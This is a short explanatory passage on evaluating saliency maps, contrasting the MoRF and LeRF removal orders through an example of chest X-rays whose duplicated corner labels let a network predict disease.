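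The disagreement between the orders can also be useful. Suppose a hospital's chest X-rays carry the same label in two corners, and a network uses either label to predict a disease. Someone who wants to clean the training images must find both labels. A map that marks only one would do well under LeRF, even though the network would use the other label once that one was removed. MoRF is the better test here, because a map scores higher if it ranks both labels at the top. A doctor who wants to see the smallest part of a scan that is enough for the network's diagnosis should instead choose a map by LeRF.
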